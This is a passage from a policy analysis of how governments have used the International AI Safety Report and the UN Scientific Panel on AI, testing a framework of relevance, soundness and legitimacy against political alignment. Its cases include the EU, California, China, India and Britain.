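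Governments took only part of this advice. There are two reports, one broader than the other, but the UN Panel's report is also annual and led by scientists. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

The warning about dilution seems to have been wrong. Tucker and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the Panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harm that existing systems do. The warning about legitimacy has held up better. Officials who have negotiated an IPCC summary know the text and have some stake in it, whereas no official had a comparable reason to read the Panel's report before July.

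Pouget and colleagues also considered a UN committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists write reports that governments review but don't approve. They thought this arrangement worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The UN Panel gives governments even less of a role, and AI changes every few months.

The proposal for a permanent home has made no progress yet. Pouget and colleagues rated one candidate, the network of AI safety institutes, "strong" at withstanding political disputes but weak on including poorer countries. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and follows American guidance on testing, so the "strong" rating now looks too high. Their other two candidates, the OECD and the International Science Council, remain possible.

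### Could a scientific conference do better?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, build this consensus without going through governments. Bommasani helped write the Report and calls it the best available synthesis of the evidence, but nobody had the job of getting researchers to agree on what that evidence means for policy. NeurIPS would borrow methods from the IPCC, such as open nominations, working groups that argue until they reach agreement, and standard terms for likelihood where they can't.

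Bommasani thought the AI summits were too political for this. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris told the Bletchley summit that the US wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, but Bommasani thought conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

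A consensus of this kind could make the science clearer and more credible. It could also help meet one of Carol Weiss's conditions, that findings be clear-cut, if researchers could narrow the Report's very wide range of scenarios for 2030. But the assessments don't seem to lack credibility. The US did not attack the Panel's science, and there is no sign that the Paris or New Delhi negotiators left out the Report because they doubted its findings.

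Bommasani also uses "legitimacy" differently. He means a process that is open to scientists, whereas the developing countries' bloc at the UN was asking for a say for their governments. A conference of researchers would not meet that demand. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN Panel existed and added in a footnote that the Panel's role might be at risk after President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025.

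### Predictions and outcomes

The most informative cases are those where the framework and political alignment predict different things.

| Case | Predicted from the three qualities | Predicted from political alignment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's Code and the Report | Use | Use | Cited in the second draft, absent from the final safety chapter |
| California and the Report | Use | Use | Heavy use by the working group |
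| New Delhi declaration and the Report | Some use | No use | Not named |
| US support for the Report, 2025 to 2026 | No change | Loss of support | Loss of support |
| China and the Report | Some use | Unclear | Risk categories reportedly in Chinese law |
| Developing countries and the UN Panel | Use | Use | Very little visible so far |

#### Did the Report become less salient?

Ministers at Seoul named the Report, but the signatories at Paris and New Delhi did not, although it had more contributors and more evidence each time. The Report had become less salient because the hosts had decided to write about AI's opportunities, and a report about AI's risks was bound to be less relevant to that. Saying that its salience fell therefore only restates that governments' interests had changed. The framework would add to the explanation only if a change in the Report itself had made it less relevant.

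No such change matches the timing. The interim version came out only days before the Seoul meeting, and the later editions gave negotiators slightly more time. The 2026 edition dropped several subjects that many governments care about, which might have reduced its influence in New Delhi. But the 2025 edition covered all of them, and the Paris signatories still ignored it.

India is the clearest case against the framework. It had a nominee on the advisory panel, and one of its ministers wrote a foreword. The Indian government therefore had good reason to consider the Report fair and sound, but the declaration still left it out.

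#### China

The Chinese government backed the Report's 2026 edition. Participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that the Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk "appear in Chinese AI law" and are driving further work on tracking risks. If so, China has used the Report as few other countries have, even though the British government runs much of the secretariat. That would suggest that one nominee and a chance to comment were enough to make the Report legitimate to the Chinese government.

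The evidence is thin, though. The summary doesn't name the speakers or the law, and three categories this broad could easily have come from Chinese officials' own work or from the Bletchley discussions, in which China took part. Chinese institutions have paid attention to both assessments. China Daily covered the 2026 edition, and Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) appeared five days after the Panel's report, but coverage like this is only the lowest level of uptake.

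#### Has legitimacy brought the UN Panel more use?

So far, the Panel's wide membership and its chapter on the AI divide have not had the expected effect. Few of the early speakers on the second afternoon in Geneva mentioned the Panel. Developing countries, to which these features should have mattered most, talked about the divide without citing the Panel. Political alignment doesn't explain this either, because the Panel's findings on unequal capacity support what these governments were already asking for.

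The simplest explanation for the Panel's limited influence is that it has not had enough time. The Report was not much faster. Five months after its interim version appeared, it had been mentioned in the Seoul statement, but the EU's drafters had not yet cited it. The Panel is now at the same stage and has a roughly similar record.

In late November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that deals with support for the Panel and the Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Panel had not become less popular, although the margin was much narrower than in February's vote of 117 to 2. The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand complained mainly about procedure.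 Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the Panel's existing mandate.

None of the reported objections was about the Panel's findings. Sputnik's Chinese-language article *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) reports that the draft also warns against AI becoming the privilege of a few countries or companies. The Panel's findings were relevant to that warning, because it had reported that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

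The Panel may not have long to use its standing to influence policy. Its members serve until February 2029, but participants in the July discussion pointed out that the Global Dialogue, its one guaranteed audience, is mandated to meet only once more.

#### What the framework leaves out

The framework works best where people already wanted evidence, as California's working group did. Legitimacy probably mattered less there than at the UN, because the group could have used the Report without caring how many governments had nominated advisers. The three qualities help explain why the group chose the Report over other sources, but not why Governor Newsom had asked for evidence.

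Both explanations work less well for Britain. The government had commissioned the Report and kept supporting it, and its subject was exactly what peers and MPs were debating in 2026. Under the framework, the Report should have been influential there, and nobody in power was hostile to it. But ministers and MPs cited MI5, the AI Security Institute and their own witnesses. Officials could consider the Report relevant, sound and fair and still consult people they knew instead.
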